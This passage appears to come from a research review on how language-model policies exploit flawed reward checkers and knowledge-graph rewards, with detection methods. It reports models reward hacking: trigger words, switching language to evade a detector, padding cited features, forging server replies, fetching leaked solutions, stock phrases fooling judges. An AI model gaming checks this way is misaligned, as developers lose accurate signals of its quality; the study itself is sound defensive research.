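Random errors mostly delayed learning, although when the checker rejected half of OLMo's correct answers, OLMo had not caught up by the end of training. False negatives tied to a format also delayed learning but did not prevent it, because the models learned to avoid the format. Even when the checker rejected every answer in English, both models learned the arithmetic after finding a way around the checker. Qwen answered in Chinese, and OLMo inserted repetitive words that made the language detector misclassify its answers. A policy cannot get around a checker that rejects every answer in a subject area, so it would learn nothing there.

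False positives that depended on the output did much more damage. A checker that accepted near misses was accepting almost every wrong answer by about step 50. Nearly all outputs then earned the same reward, and learning stalled.

Reducing the checker's errors did not always reduce the harm. Egashira and colleagues halved the range of near misses the checker accepted, allowing only those above the true value or only those below it. The checker accepted fewer wrong answers at the start of training, but the models ended up less accurate, especially OLMo. The one-sided reward probably pushed them towards consistently overestimating or underestimating.

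### Why "python" and "Certainly" had different effects

The checker treated "Certainly" and "Python" identically. "Certainly" usually opened a normal, mostly correct solution, but "Python" came with invented results, so rewarding "Python" also reinforced bad arithmetic.

Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with the *conditional advantage* of a trigger t:

C(t) = average of A*(y) over the outputs y that contain t

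Here A*(y) is the advantage output y would get from a true checker. Suppose two of four outputs are correct, so the four true advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. Then C is +1 if the trigger appears only in the two correct outputs, −1 if it appears only in the two wrong ones, and 0 if it appears in one of each.

One test of the idea used 51 three-token phrases that each appeared in 5% to 15% of the untrained OLMo model's outputs. A separate copy of the model was trained for each phrase, with a checker that accepted any output containing that phrase. Four of the phrases show the pattern.

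| Phrase | Share of outputs before training | Conditional advantage | True accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

Phrases with a positive conditional advantage spread along with correct answers and led to a plateau. Phrases with a negative conditional advantage caused collapse if they were common at the start. For example, the model rewarded for "reason step by" began repeating its instructions instead of solving the problem. Rarer phrases with a negative advantage tended to disappear before they did harm.

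The trigger also has to work reliably. When the checker accepted "python" only 80% of the time, training was slow but did not fully collapse. At 50%, the models stopped exploiting the word and learned almost normally. The starting model matters too. For a model already trained to follow instructions, accepting near misses caused collapse at all but the smallest tolerance. A 32-billion-parameter OLMo model showed the same main pattern of delay, plateau and collapse, so the effect is not confined to very small models.

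Moya and colleagues derive a related condition, under which the share of accepted outputs that are wrong grows when the sum of two terms is positive. The first term measures whether parameter changes that favour correct outputs over rejected ones also favour wrongly accepted outputs over correct ones. It can be negative, which holds exploitation back. The second term is never negative and increases with the share of accepted outputs that are already wrong, so exploitation can reinforce itself once it starts.

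Occasional use of a true checker helped with plateaus more than with collapse. Egashira and colleagues found that replacing the flawed checker with a true one on every tenth step was enough to turn the plateaus into delays, but the trigger "python" still caused collapse. Preventing collapse took a true checker on every second step. Even then, the models usually kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning. The flawed checker accepted everything at that point, so all the useful feedback came from the true one.

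### Errors on one question and errors on every question

"Python" earned a reward on every question, whereas a wrong birthplace earns one only on questions about that person. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) isolated this difference with a very small model, of about 100,000 parameters, that learned 64 multiplications. For each question, the checker accepted the right answer and one wrong one. The number of errors stayed the same, but the number of questions that shared a wrong answer varied.

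With GRPO, the share of accepted answers that were wrong fell by about 10 percentage points when each question had its own wrong answer, but rose by about 66 points when all 64 questions shared the same one.

Training amplifies a wrong answer more when the checker accepts it on every question than on just one, because the same parameters produce the answers to all the questions. Suppose the checker wrongly accepts "11", which is never the product of two numbers from 2 to 9. If it accepts "11" on only one question, updates on that question make "11" more likely, while updates on the other 63 make it less likely wherever the model produces it. If it accepts "11" on every question, nothing makes that answer less likely. When Li and colleagues gave each question its own copy of the model, it no longer mattered whether the questions shared the wrong answer.

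One analysis predicts that a wrong answer tends to spread when the checker's acceptance rate for it, across the questions where the model gives it, is roughly higher than the checker's overall acceptance rate. The overall rate rises during training, so a wrong answer can spread early and decline later. The step size also matters. With a different training algorithm and the largest steps, training amplified even the errors confined to a single question.

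In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) examined naturally occurring errors. MBPP, a set of small programming tasks, has about three tests per task, and some wrong programs pass them. Zhang trained one copy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on these tests and another on a much larger set of tests for the same tasks. The small test set gave 8.37 points more reward, but on new tasks the two copies differed by only 0.20 points.

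The model did not learn to exploit the gaps within 400 steps. Programs that failed the larger test set made up 14.5% of the rewarded programs in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, a difference too small to indicate a trend. A review of all 2,821 such programs found that just under half were actually wrong, and untrained models already made the same kinds of mistake. The share of rewarded programs that failed the larger test set was also flat for one of two other small models and fell for the other. Each gap in these tests affects a particular task, so the result fits the multiplication experiment. Larger models or longer training could produce a different result.

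### A rule base with answers that a program can compute

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the case of a fixed knowledge base. It uses a list of access rules to determine whether an AI agent may take an action, such as sending an email. The result depends on features such as the user's role, the strength of the login and whether the message contains personal data. These features can combine in 124,416 ways, few enough for a program to compute the result for every one.

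The policy receives the rules, a case and the decision, and writes a short explanation. The program can score the explanation exactly because it knows every *minimal sufficient reason*, a set of features that settles the decision whatever the other features are and from which nothing can be removed. For example, if a rule blocks any intern from sending personal data to a public address, those three features may form such a reason. The score combines two quantities:

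- Precision is the share of the cited features that belong to at least one minimal sufficient reason.
- Recall is the largest share of any single minimal sufficient reason that the explanation cites.

The true reward is the F1 of precision and recall, minus penalties for excessive length or for stating the wrong decision. One explanation from the experiment cited eight features, five of them irrelevant. Its precision was 0.375 and its recall was 1, for a score of about 0.55.

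Arunkumar and colleagues then built seven kinds of flawed checker:

- The *outcome-only* checker looks only at whether the explanation states the right decision.
- The *sufficiency* checker tests how far the cited features settle the decision and ignores irrelevant extras.
- The *recall-only* checker uses recall without precision.
- The *noisy* checker randomly misreads whether the text cites each feature, at a rate of 5%, 15% or 30%.
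- The *merged-category* checker cannot tell related features apart, such as different warnings about a message's contents.
- The *deleted-rule* checker works from a rule list with one rule missing.
- The *judge* uses a language model to identify the cited features.

### Auditing a checker before training

Testing the checker without a policy can show how badly it ranks explanations. Arunkumar and colleagues wrote six kinds of explanation for each of 60 cases, including good ones, padded ones that cite every feature and ones that cite only irrelevant features. They computed the *selection error*, the probability that the checker scores the worse of two explanations higher when their true quality differs. A tie counts as half an error. They also recorded whether the checker was *optimistic*, scoring explanations too high on average, or *pessimistic*, scoring them too low.

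GRPO learns only from differences within a group, so a checker does no harm if it scores every explanation too low by the same amount. But if it scores a padded explanation above a precise one, training reinforces padding.

The training runs started from a 4-billion-parameter model that had learned by imitation and scored 0.731 on held-out rule lists. Each run lasted 150 steps. Where the table gives two results, they come from separate runs.

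| Checker | Selection error | Average error in score | True quality after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Sufficiency | 0.209 | +0.185 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall-only | 0.193 | +0.052 | 0.692 |
| Outcome-only | 0.453 | +0.163 | 0.714 |
| Noisy, 5% | 0.080 | −0.027 | 0.821 |
| Noisy, 15% | 0.192 | −0.060 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Noisy, 30% | 0.351 | −0.117 | 0.641 |
| Merged-category | 0.036 | +0.020 | 0.844, 0.806 |
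| Deleted-rule | 0.066 | −0.083 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Judge | 0.090 | −0.067 | 0.865 |

These audit figures come from rule lists like those used in training. The researchers calculated them only after the first training runs, but an earlier audit of a single rule list gave similar values for the sufficiency checker (0.208) and the outcome-only checker (0.504).

### Padding and lost feedback

Policies exploited the sufficiency checker most clearly. In one run, the final policy's average score from the checker was 0.940, while true quality had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. The policy had learned *padding*, citing more features so that the relevant ones were almost certain to be among them. The average number of cited features rose from 6.0 to 7.5 in that run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in the other, even though the explanations became shorter. The recall-only checker also led to padding, with a final score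 of 0.974 when true quality was 0.692.

Training with the outcome-only checker stalled almost at once. Every explanation stated the right decision, so all eight outputs in a group usually earned the same reward. In 137 of the 150 steps, rewards did not differ within a group, so the policy did not change. Training with the noisy checkers never stalled in this way, but heavier noise led to worse explanations.

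Deleting a rule did no measurable harm in training. One rule was removed from each list used for training, and both runs ended within or close to the range reached with the exact checker. In the audit of a single rule list, removing the most influential rule changed 10.1% of all 124,416 decisions, and removing any of the other seven changed between 2.3% and 6.1%. The 10.1% figure does not describe the training lists, so the experiment does not show that training tolerates an error that large.

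One likely reason for the result is that the prompt already gave the policy the correct decision. Where the missing rule changed the decision, the checker would penalise every output that repeated the correct decision, lowering the whole group's scores equally and leaving the ranking unchanged.

Merging categories also did little harm in one run. In the other, true quality ended 0.065 below the exact checker's average, slightly more than the 0.05 limit the researchers had set for a harmless flaw. The language-model judge did no measurable harm in its single run.

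### Predicting the damage

Arunkumar and colleagues summarise the runs with a formula:

damage ≈ β · s · u

Damage is the loss in true quality compared with the exact checker's average of 0.871. Predicted damage is β × s × u, where s is the selection error and u is the share of training steps in which rewards differ within the group, so that the policy changes. The fitted β is 1.81 for optimistic checkers and 0.77 for pessimistic ones. In the first sufficiency run, s was 0.209 and u was 0.547, so the predicted damage was 1.81 × 0.209 × 0.547 ≈ 0.21. The actual damage was 0.204.

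The higher β means an optimistic checker did about 2.3 times as much damage for the same amount of misranking. The proposed explanation is that an optimistic checker tends to reward some bad behaviour that the policy can learn, such as padding, while a pessimistic one mostly wastes good examples. The formula did worse for the outcome-only run, predicting a loss of about 0.07 when the actual loss was 0.158. It also rests on only 13 runs and describes data the researchers already had, so they tested it again with a second version of the training program.

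The new runs used two small models, Qwen3-4B and Phi-3.5-mini, with various settings. The sufficiency checker reduced true quality in all 10 comparisons, by more than two standard errors in seven of them, and always increased the number of cited features. As before, optimistic checkers did more damage for a given selection error, and the deleted-rule and merged-category checkers did little harm.

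The size of the damage did not replicate. The sufficiency checker reduced quality by 0.218 in the original runs but by only 0.017 to 0.096 in the new ones. For one new run, the original formula predicted a loss of 0.311, but the actual loss was 0.084. Differences in the number of trainable parameters and in numerical precision did not explain the gap. The new values of β were 0.565 and 0.175, and their ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 10.5. The audit can therefore help identify a dangerous checker, but it cannot yet predict how much quality a policy will lose.

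The researchers also tried 14 real access policies. Training on them was uninformative because the task was too easy, and no flawed checker caused measurable damage. But a model that had learned to pad when trained on the artificial rules kept padding when given five of these policies. Its F1 of 0.779 was the highest of the six models tested, although the differences were within the margin of error. F1 was evidently too lenient on these policies to reveal the padding. All the trained models had about 4 billion parameters, and the measurable damage comes from one family of artificial rule lists.

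### What this implies for knowledge bases

Gupta and Joshi call the lack of a theory of exploitable errors the largest gap in research on flawed checkers. The multiplication study has since supplied part of that theory, but only for a tiny model. None of these experiments trained a policy on a knowledge graph, so the following table is an inference from them.

| Flaw | Can the policy trigger it? | Closest experiment | Likely result |
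|---|---|---|---|
| Missing fact, closed-world scoring | It gains nothing by doing so, but it can avoid the flaw | Checker that rejects English | Delay and a narrower range of answers |
| Isolated wrong entry | Only when that question comes up | A different wrong answer for each multiplication | Little spread to other questions |
| Wrong entries that share a pattern | Yes, across many questions | The same wrong answer for every multiplication | Spread of the pattern |
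| Spurious path | Yes, where the route works for a class of questions | "Certainly" and the outcome-only checker | Plateau |
| Credit for names | Yes, on almost any question | Recall-only checker | Padding |

A policy can avoid the gaps in a graph by giving only answers that the graph stores, much as Qwen avoided English. This did little harm in the arithmetic experiments, because each sum has one answer and the model could still give it. The harm is greater for relations with several answers, such as prizes. Under open-world scoring, the policy can trigger errors at any time by making false claims that can't be checked against the graph, which makes a plateau or collapse more likely.

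Isolated wrong entries should spread less, but they can still do harm. Zhu and Kang's wrong labels reduced accuracy even though each applied to a single question. The deleted-rule result offers limited reassurance, because a missing rule left most of the ranking intact, whereas a wrong birthplace reverses it completely by giving Paris 1 and Warsaw 0. Errors with something in common, such as entries that all date from 2020 or queries that all leave out DISTINCT, are a greater danger.

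The merged-category result also doesn't show that partial credit for vague answers is safe. Partial credit for general codes can reward a vague answer more than a precise one. The checker behind that result treated related features as equivalent, but it did not reward vague explanations more than precise ones.

The effect of training on a spurious path depends on how often the path leads to the right answer. If inferring people's birthplaces from their workplaces is more reliable than the policy's other methods, the path has a positive conditional advantage when the intended reward depends only on the answer. Training should then make the path more common, and accuracy should stall at the level the path allows. If the path is less reliable but a flawed graph rewards it anyway, its conditional advantage is negative and collapse is possible.

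Credit for naming concepts on the stored path is most like the recall-only checker, since both reward expected items and ignore extras. But padding was easy in the access-rule experiment because there were only ten features to cite. A medical graph has too many concepts for a policy to list them all, so it has to guess which ones are on the stored path, though it can often infer some from the question and answer options. Arunkumar and colleagues recommend adding a precision term to such rewards, so that each irrelevant item the policy names lowers its score.

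## How often it happens

There are three rates that could answer this question, and they are easy to confuse:

- The *entry error rate* is the share of entries in the resource that are wrong.
- The *false-reward share* is the share of rewarded outputs that are false positives.
- The *takeover rate* is the share of training runs in which the policy comes to exploit the resource.

The entry error rate depends only on the knowledge base or ontology. The false-reward share also depends on what the policy outputs, and the takeover rate depends on how training changes those outputs.

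### From wrong answers to false rewards

A checker that rarely accepts wrong answers can still give many false rewards if most answers are wrong. Suppose 10% of a policy's answers are right, and the checker accepts all of those plus 2% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, it accepts 100 right ones and 18 of the 900 wrong ones. About 15% of the rewards (18 of 118) are therefore false before any optimisation.

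In general, let c be the share of answers that are right, t the share of right answers the checker accepts and f the share of wrong answers it accepts. Then

false-reward share = f(1 − c) / [f(1 − c) + tc]

| Answers that are right (c) | Right answers accepted (t) | Wrong answers accepted (f) | False-reward share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 2% | 15% |
| 50% | 100% | 2% | 2% |
| 1% | 100% | 2% | 66% |
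| 10% | 50% | 2% | 26% |
| 10% | 100% | 50% | 82% |

The false-reward share falls as the policy gets better at the task, so a high share early in training does not by itself mean the policy is exploiting the checker. The share rises when the resource lacks half of the true answers, even though the checker accepts no more wrong ones. In the last row, the policy has learned to trigger an error, and the same checker now accepts half of the policy's wrong answers.

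Zhang's experiment with leaky programming tests shows that the three rates can differ widely. An audit before training flagged 77 of the 250 training tasks (31%) as having leaky tests. About 15% of rewarded programs failed the larger test set, with a share of 45.9% in the flagged tasks and 2.1% elsewhere. In 12% to 14% of the groups with at least one rewarded program, every rewarded program failed the larger test set, so those groups provided no training signal towards better code. Even so, exploitation did not take over in any of the three models.

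### Error rates across 58 studies

Gupta and Joshi's October 2026 review found no single typical error rate across its 58 studies. Whether a checker mostly rejects right answers or mostly accepts wrong ones depends on what it tests and who built it.

| Checker | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based, MATH-500 | 0% | 10.4% |
| Language model, MATH-500 | 33.6% | 16.2% |
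| AceMath-7B-RM, a learned reward model | 2.0% | 39.2% |
| Weak language-model judge, medical checklists | 10.3% | 6.8% |
| Weak language-model judge, science checklists | 19.8% | 4.4% |

In another study, rule-based checkers rejected an average of 7% to 14% of correct answers in mathematics and 42% to 65% in general science. A knowledge graph lookup also compares an answer with a stored one, so it probably rejects correct answers more often than it accepts wrong ones. But rules that test only a proxy for the goal, such as a path-alignment reward that checks for names, tend to accept answers they should reject, as in the train problems where models listed labels.

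The rates are easy to mix up, as one figure in the review shows. Gupta and Joshi write that the small test set in Zhang's study accepts 15.3% of the programs that the larger set rejects, but Zhang defines leakiness as the share of *accepted* programs that the larger set rejects. In the worked example above, the first rate was 2% and the second was 15%.

Error rates also rise when someone looks for a checker's weak points. In one study, single symbols or stock opening phrases made language-model judges accept wrong answers far more often. The average false-acceptance rate was 6.0% for the most resistant of the four models the review lists and 80.6% for Llama-3-70B.

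The review cites a benchmark of complete AI agents in which 13 frontier models worked with tools and were graded by scripts. Exploit rates ranged from 0% to 22.3%. The models had already finished training, so these rates describe how often they exploit a grader, not how many training runs go wrong.

A few of the studies come closer to a takeover rate:

| Training setup | How often exploitation took hold |
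|---|---|
| A language model judges maths answers | 5 of 10 runs collapsed, mostly into empty outputs |
| The policy can overwrite the test program | 2 of 8 models |
| The same, after imitating examples of which 1.2% contained cheating | 2 of 6 models |
| A judge has a planted bias | 6 of 8 biases |

An average of these results would mean little, because most of the setups had a known or planted weakness. The samples are also tiny. Five of the ten runs with the maths judge collapsed, and even if those runs were representative, that result would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from 19% to 81%.

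Gupta and Joshi warn that most published error rates are measured on a fixed set of outputs, whereas a policy's outputs change during training. These rates may therefore understate how many exploitable errors a trained policy finds. In one study, a checker without a reference answer accepted 32% of the wrong answers from weaker models but 83% of those from stronger ones. That study compared different models instead of following one through training, and Gupta and Joshi say that nobody has measured the effect directly in reinforcement learning.

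In related evidence from training with checklists, the share of newly credited items that were wrong grew from 39% to 65% with a weak medical judge, but there was no such trend with a strong judge. The leaky programming tests are a counterexample to the warning, because the audit before training gave 15.3%, almost the same as the share during training.

The review cites no study of a reward computed from a knowledge graph or an ontology. Of the 46 studies that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model, and most of the tasks are mathematical.

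### Reward flaws in 147 training environments

A company's record of repairs shows more broadly how common flawed rewards are. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) describe training a 120-billion-parameter model on 147 environments, each a set of tasks with its own scoring program. They audited the environments before training, then inspected the model's behaviour every one to three days during the run. The table counts environments that needed at least one repair of each kind.

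| Reward flaw | What it allowed | Environments | Share of 147 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference leakage | Feedback, metadata or error messages revealed answers, grading criteria or hidden test names | 60 | 41% |
| Constant-answer floor | One fixed response earned much of the score | 16 | 11% |
| Delegation | A program meant to be written from scratch used existing software to do the work | 15 | 10% |
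| Recoverable solution | The agent could find the solution in files, version history or online | 14 | 10% |
| Reward design | For example, reward grew with the number of tool calls, or passive play scored as well as active play | 11 | 7% |
| Lookup table | A program stored the outputs for the public test inputs | 2 | 1% |

An environment can appear in several rows, so the counts cannot be added up. Another 34 environments had grading mistakes or broken tasks, including wrong reference answers and tasks that no one could pass.

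These figures are closer to an error rate for scoring programs, like the share of wrong entries in a knowledge base, than to a measure of how often exploits take over a policy's behavior. They count flaws that the team repaired, including environments that leaked answers, even if the policy never used those answers. They omit flaws that the team missed, and all the environments came from one training effort.

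Some individual cases show how often the policy used a flaw. In an environment for building a WebAssembly interpreter, a program that printed "error" for every input earned 75% of the best honest score, and 53 of 225 sessions (24%) ended at exactly that score. In another environment, the team removed later versions of the code that contained the solution. In an audit after the removal, 24 of 66 sessions fetched the code or the fix from the internet instead. Those sessions scored 0.58 on average, and the rest scored 0.05.

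A chemistry environment comes closest to an ontology reward. The model had to name the starting materials for a given product, and a program scored its answer by structural similarity to the stored starting materials. Submitting the product itself earned 0.67, more than honest wrong answers earned on average (0.37 to 0.59), because a product shares most of its structure with its starting materials. A reward that gives credit for related medical concepts could have the same weakness if repeating a concept from the question scored well.

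### Published runs with graphs, ontologies and rules

The table below covers ten studies or systems that trained a policy on a reward from a knowledge graph, an ontology or a rule base. A measure of truth is independent if its answers don't come from the resource behind the reward. KG-R1 is the system from *Efficient and Transferable Agentic Knowledge Graph RAG via Reinforcement Learning*.

| Study or system | Resource | Reward | Independent measure of truth | Exploitation reported |
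|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | Five graphs | Stored or estimated answer, with or without path quality | No: path quality came from the same graph | Path quality fell early in training while accuracy rose |
| Blübaum and Heindorf | CauseNet | Reaching the stored effect | Yes: web evidence for 167 paths | 29 paths were wrong |
| Yan and colleagues | Disease and symptom graph | Graph score of the disease named | Yes: diagnoses in four test sets | None: accuracy rose |
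| Istrate and colleagues | Gene Ontology | Agreement with stored descriptions | Yes: laboratory measurements | More false alarms, cause unclear |
| Arunkumar and colleagues | Access rules | Exact or deliberately flawed score | Yes: the exact score | Padding |
| Kansal and Jha | UMLS graph | Right option and names on the path | No | Only for a separate reward for thinking style |
| Stephen and Jha | Neuroscience textbook graph | Right option, then names on the path | No | None |
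| Fonseka and Jha | Two disease graphs | Right option, then names on the path | No | None in the main results |
| *KG-Hopper* | Freebase and Wikidata | Answer, searches, format and judged reasoning | No: question sets for the same graphs | None |
| KG-R1 | Freebase | Answer, format and retrieval | No: question sets for the same graph | Forged server replies under PPO |

There is no published estimate of how often policies exploit this class of rewards. One can't be calculated from the table because the studies trained different models with different rewards, and most did not look for exploitation systematically.

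There is hardly any evidence on the false-reward share either. The nearest figure comes from Blübaum and Heindorf, where 29 of 167 paths (17%) were wrong. Those paths came from test questions, so they do not show how often the training reward went to wrong paths or whether that share grew.

After the imitation stage, Fonseka and Jha tested their models on every triple and used language models to review the failures. The reviewers judged between 0.7% and 1.0% of all triples to be invalid, depending on the model and the disease. This review would have missed any false triple a model had learned, because the model's answer would have matched the graph and not been counted as a failure.

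### Hard to exploit or hard to see?

Reports may be few because these rewards are hard to exploit. The best evidence comes from the leaky programming tests, where Zhang extended training from 400 to 800 steps and still found no growth in false rewards. Each leak was specific to one task, so the result is relevant to isolated errors in a graph. A rule-based maths checker also stayed stable in the comparison with learned checkers. Yan and colleagues' models became better at diagnosis when trained on a graph reward, as measured by a test that did not depend on the graph.

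Zhang's models had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and the experiment could not reliably detect losses between about 0.2 and 1.5 percentage points. The result may also not extend to rewards for naming concepts.

The other explanation is that few studies could have detected exploitation if it had occurred. Six of the ten studies in the table had no independent measure of truth. Exploitation in KG-R1 was easy to notice because accuracy collapsed. But a model that mentions a few extra medical concepts while choosing the right option looks normal, and its test score may not change.

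Stephen and Jha say their method mitigates reward hacking, but they leave a systematic study of the model's reasoning to future work. In *KG-Hopper*, Llama-3.3-70B scores the reasoning. Stock phrases and single symbols fooled an earlier Llama model of the same size 80.6% of the time. *KG-Hopper* reports rising rewards and better answers, but no separate check that the reasoning scores were accurate.

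Some training runs may also have been too short for exploitation to appear. *KG-Hopper* trained on 2,000 questions twice in batches of 16, which gives at most about 250 updates. In the checklist experiments that Gupta and Joshi review, policies took between 68 and 478 steps to exploit a planted bias. The shortcut in the train problems became visible only after about 250 steps. These step counts come from different models and tasks, so they are only a rough guide.

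The lack of reports proves little about how often exploitation occurs. If it occurs in half of all studies but is detected in only 10% of those, the chance that none of five studies reports it is 0.95⁵, or 77%. If it were detected in 80% of them, the chance would be 0.6⁵, or about 8%. Studies that test on the same graph that supplies the reward, and score by counting correct options, are closer to the first case.

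The evidence therefore differs by kind of flaw. For isolated wrong entries, there is some direct evidence that false rewards need not grow, at least in small models. For path-alignment rewards, we can infer little from the lack of reports, because none of the knowledge-graph studies in the table made the comparison that Zhang made for code. Zhang trained one copy of a model on the flawed reward and another on a stricter one, then scored both by the stricter standard.

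## How to detect it

Zhang could compare two copies of a model because the same programming tasks also had a much larger set of tests. Most knowledge graphs have no stricter version to score against, so developers have to combine weaker methods, none of which catches every kind of flaw. They can examine the graph and the matcher before training, and the policy's outputs during or after training.

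### Why the usual evidence is not enough

Reward can rise whether a policy is learning or exploiting the reward signal. Gupta and Joshi describe a run that used the majority answer among the model's own outputs as the answer key. The share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps, while the reward kept rising.

High accuracy on held-out questions from the same graph is weak evidence, because the test shares the graph's errors. Even a high score on a test with correct answers does not show that a model uses what the graph means. *Learning to Deceive Knowledge Graph Augmented Models via Targeted Perturbation* (Raman, Chan and colleagues, 2020) studied models that read a graph of everyday knowledge while answering questions. After training, the researchers froze each model and altered every link in the graph. On the test set OpenBookQA, one model scored 68.0% with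 the real graph and 67.0% to 67.7% with the altered ones, compared with 62.0% for a model without a graph. With all but ten links deleted, it still scored 67.6%. On a second test set, CommonsenseQA, four of the five alterations removed the graph's entire benefit, so the result depends on the test. These models used the graph as an input, not as a reward, but a good score after training on a graph reward may also fail to show that the model uses the graph's meaning.

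Average accuracy can also hide losses. In another study that Gupta and Joshi review, three models trained on self-generated rewards lost the ability to solve 21.6% of problems and learned to solve only 0.7% that they couldn't solve before, while their average accuracy stayed flat or rose.

Shuffling the answer options tests only whether a model relies on their order. A model that picks an option because of a wrong triple will pick that option wherever it appears. A more relevant test, which Kansal and Jha did not run, would include wrong options that name other entities from the stored path. A model that has learned to favour anything on the path would choose these options more often than other wrong ones.

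### Before training: sampling the entries

The most direct check is for experts to review a random sample of entries. Suppose they review 300 and find no errors. The highest error rate p that is still plausible at the 95% level solves

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

which gives p ≈ 1%. In a graph of a million triples, that would still allow 10,000 errors.

The usual margin of error, 1.96·√(p(1 − p)/n), is zero when a sample contains no errors, which wrongly suggests certainty. Marchesin and Silvello address the limitations of this method in *Efficient and Reliable Estimation of Knowledge Graph Accuracy*, and *Credible Intervals for Knowledge Graph Accuracy Estimation* (2025) recommends Bayesian intervals instead. If we assume beforehand that every error rate is equally likely, the Bayesian limit for 300 clean entries is also about 1%. A developer who only needs to accept or reject a batch can use acceptance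 sampling, one of the methods in *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation* (2024). Reviewers accept the batch if a sample contains no more than a fixed number of errors.

Auditing a knowledge base mainly requires expert time. In *Efficient and Reliable Estimation of Named Entity Linking Quality*, Martinelli, Marchesin and Silvello (2026) audited links from terms in biomedical abstracts to vocabularies such as UMLS. Experts checked 2,749 of 11,184 links, and the estimated accuracy was 91.5%, give or take 4.7 points. Links to overly general concepts also counted as wrong, so such an audit can find coarse entries as well as false ones.

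To save time, the experts checked up to five mentions of the same term in a row. This adapts a method from *Efficient Knowledge Graph Accuracy Evaluation* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2019), which groups triples about the same entity. Martinelli and colleagues estimate that grouping took about 29% less time than checking the same number of scattered links. However, a simple random sample of only about 130 links would give the same margin of error by the usual formula. Mentions of the same term are probably right or wrong together, so checking several adds little information. Grouping is more useful when reviewers also plan to correct the errors they find.

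A uniform sample of the knowledge base can badly underestimate how many rewards depend on wrong entries if the policy relies on the least accurate part. Suppose a graph has 100,000 triples and 500 are wrong, 400 of them in a single relation with 1,000 triples. The overall error rate is 0.5%, so a random sample of 300 has a 22% chance of containing no errors. But 40% of the triples for that relation are wrong. If training leads the policy to use this relation in half of its rewarded outputs, about 20% of its rewards will depend on wrong entries.

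The developer can sample rewards instead of entries by running the untrained policy on the training questions, drawing 300 rewarded outputs and having experts check the triples that earned those rewards. The developer has to repeat this check during training because the policy's choice of triples changes. Marchesin and Silvello (2024), in *Utility-Oriented Knowledge Graph Accuracy Estimation with Limited Annotations*, apply a related idea to DBpedia, a graph extracted from Wikipedia, by prioritizing facts that matter more for later tasks. They also found that language models used as reviewers tend to overestimate a graph's accuracy, so replacing the experts with a model could make a flawed graph look safe.

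### Before training: looking for contradictions

Programs can easily check every entry for contradictions. The rules typically require that a capital lies inside its country, a person has one birthplace and a degree is dated after its holder's birth. *KGEval* (2016) uses such connections between facts to reduce human review. For example, if a reviewer confirms that Joe Louis Arena is a stadium in the city of Detroit, it follows that Detroit is a city. In its example graph of eight facts, the method needs only three human judgements to correctly estimate the accuracy at 75%.

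*KGEval* also recommends measuring accuracy separately for each relation. In the example above, this would expose the relation with 400 wrong entries, which the overall rate of 0.5% hides.

These checks miss any error that is consistent with the rest of the graph. None of the three rules above would flag a fault in the toy graph. Paris is a city, so it is a possible birthplace for Marie Curie. Nur-Sultan was a real name for a city in Kazakhstan, and a missing prize doesn't contradict any other entry. The rules can also flag correct entries. A rule that every country has one capital would flag South Africa, which has three.

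### Before training: fuzzing the checker

Fuzzing means feeding a program large numbers of unusual inputs to find mistakes. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray applied it to programs that compute rewards. He starts with tasks whose correct answers are known and alters outputs in specific ways, such as adding a contradictory final answer. He then runs each altered output through a flawed checker and a stricter one. An output that only the flawed checker accepts points to a possible exploit.

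| Checker | Wrong outputs accepted, flawed version | Wrong outputs accepted, strict version |
|---|---|---|
| Maths answers | 83.2% | 0% |
| Calls to software tools | 86.9% | 0% |
| Computer programs | 55.7% | 0% |

Ray planted the flaws and designed the inputs to trigger them, so these rates do not show how common such flaws are. The zeros apply only to the outputs tested. However, the results show how quickly feedback can lead to an exploit. A random search over a fixed set of maths answers, using only the reward, found an exploit within two attempts in 94 of 100 trials and within four in all of them. In a longer search, the flawed maths checker gave an average reward of 0.97, but the strict checker accepted only 15% of the answers. Ray did not train a language model, so it is unknown how often one would find the same exploits.

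Fuzzing can also show which repairs matter. Requiring a marked final answer cut the flawed maths checker's false acceptances from 83% to 23%. Checking for contradictory answers made no further difference, but comparing numbers more strictly removed the rest.

Ray also tested existing software. Math-verify accepted 10 of 60 outputs that his rules counted as wrong. All 10 contained the right number but no marked final answer. A checker based on the algebra package SymPy accepted none of the 60, but it could read only 76 of the 100 test outputs, compared with 90 for math-verify. A third program, jsonschema, accepted none of 80 wrong tool calls because it could not read any of them. A low rate of false acceptances therefore means little unless the developer also reports how many outputs the checker could read.

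The same approach would suit a matcher for a knowledge graph. Useful alterations would include:

- negating a stored fact, as in "Pierre Curie was not born in Paris"
- reversing a relation, so that gastroparesis causes diabetes
- listing every city, or every concept in the question and its options
- replacing a stored name with a synonym, which should leave the reward unchanged.

Every such set should include a simpler test, recommended by Zarov and colleagues, which checks that empty outputs and fixed responses score about zero. If they don't, the policy can earn reward without reading the question. Neither method finds false entries, because an output that repeats a wrong triple looks like a correct match. Arunkumar and colleagues ran a selection-error audit before training, which measures how badly a checker ranks outputs but requires outputs whose true quality is known.

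### During training: measuring quality and error rates

The clearest warning sign during training is a reward that rises while an independent measure of quality falls. The size of the gap between them is less informative. In Arunkumar and colleagues' two deleted-rule runs, which did no measurable harm, the policy's final outputs averaged only 0.46 and 0.62 on the checker, although true quality on held-out cases was 0.84 and 0.88.

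With a knowledge graph, the independent measure of quality usually has to come from experts. If they review 200 outputs at each checkpoint, a fall in quality from 80% to 70% would be about 2.3 times the standard error of the difference, enough to justify an investigation. Detecting a smaller fall, from 80% to 75%, with the same confidence would take about 740 outputs per checkpoint.

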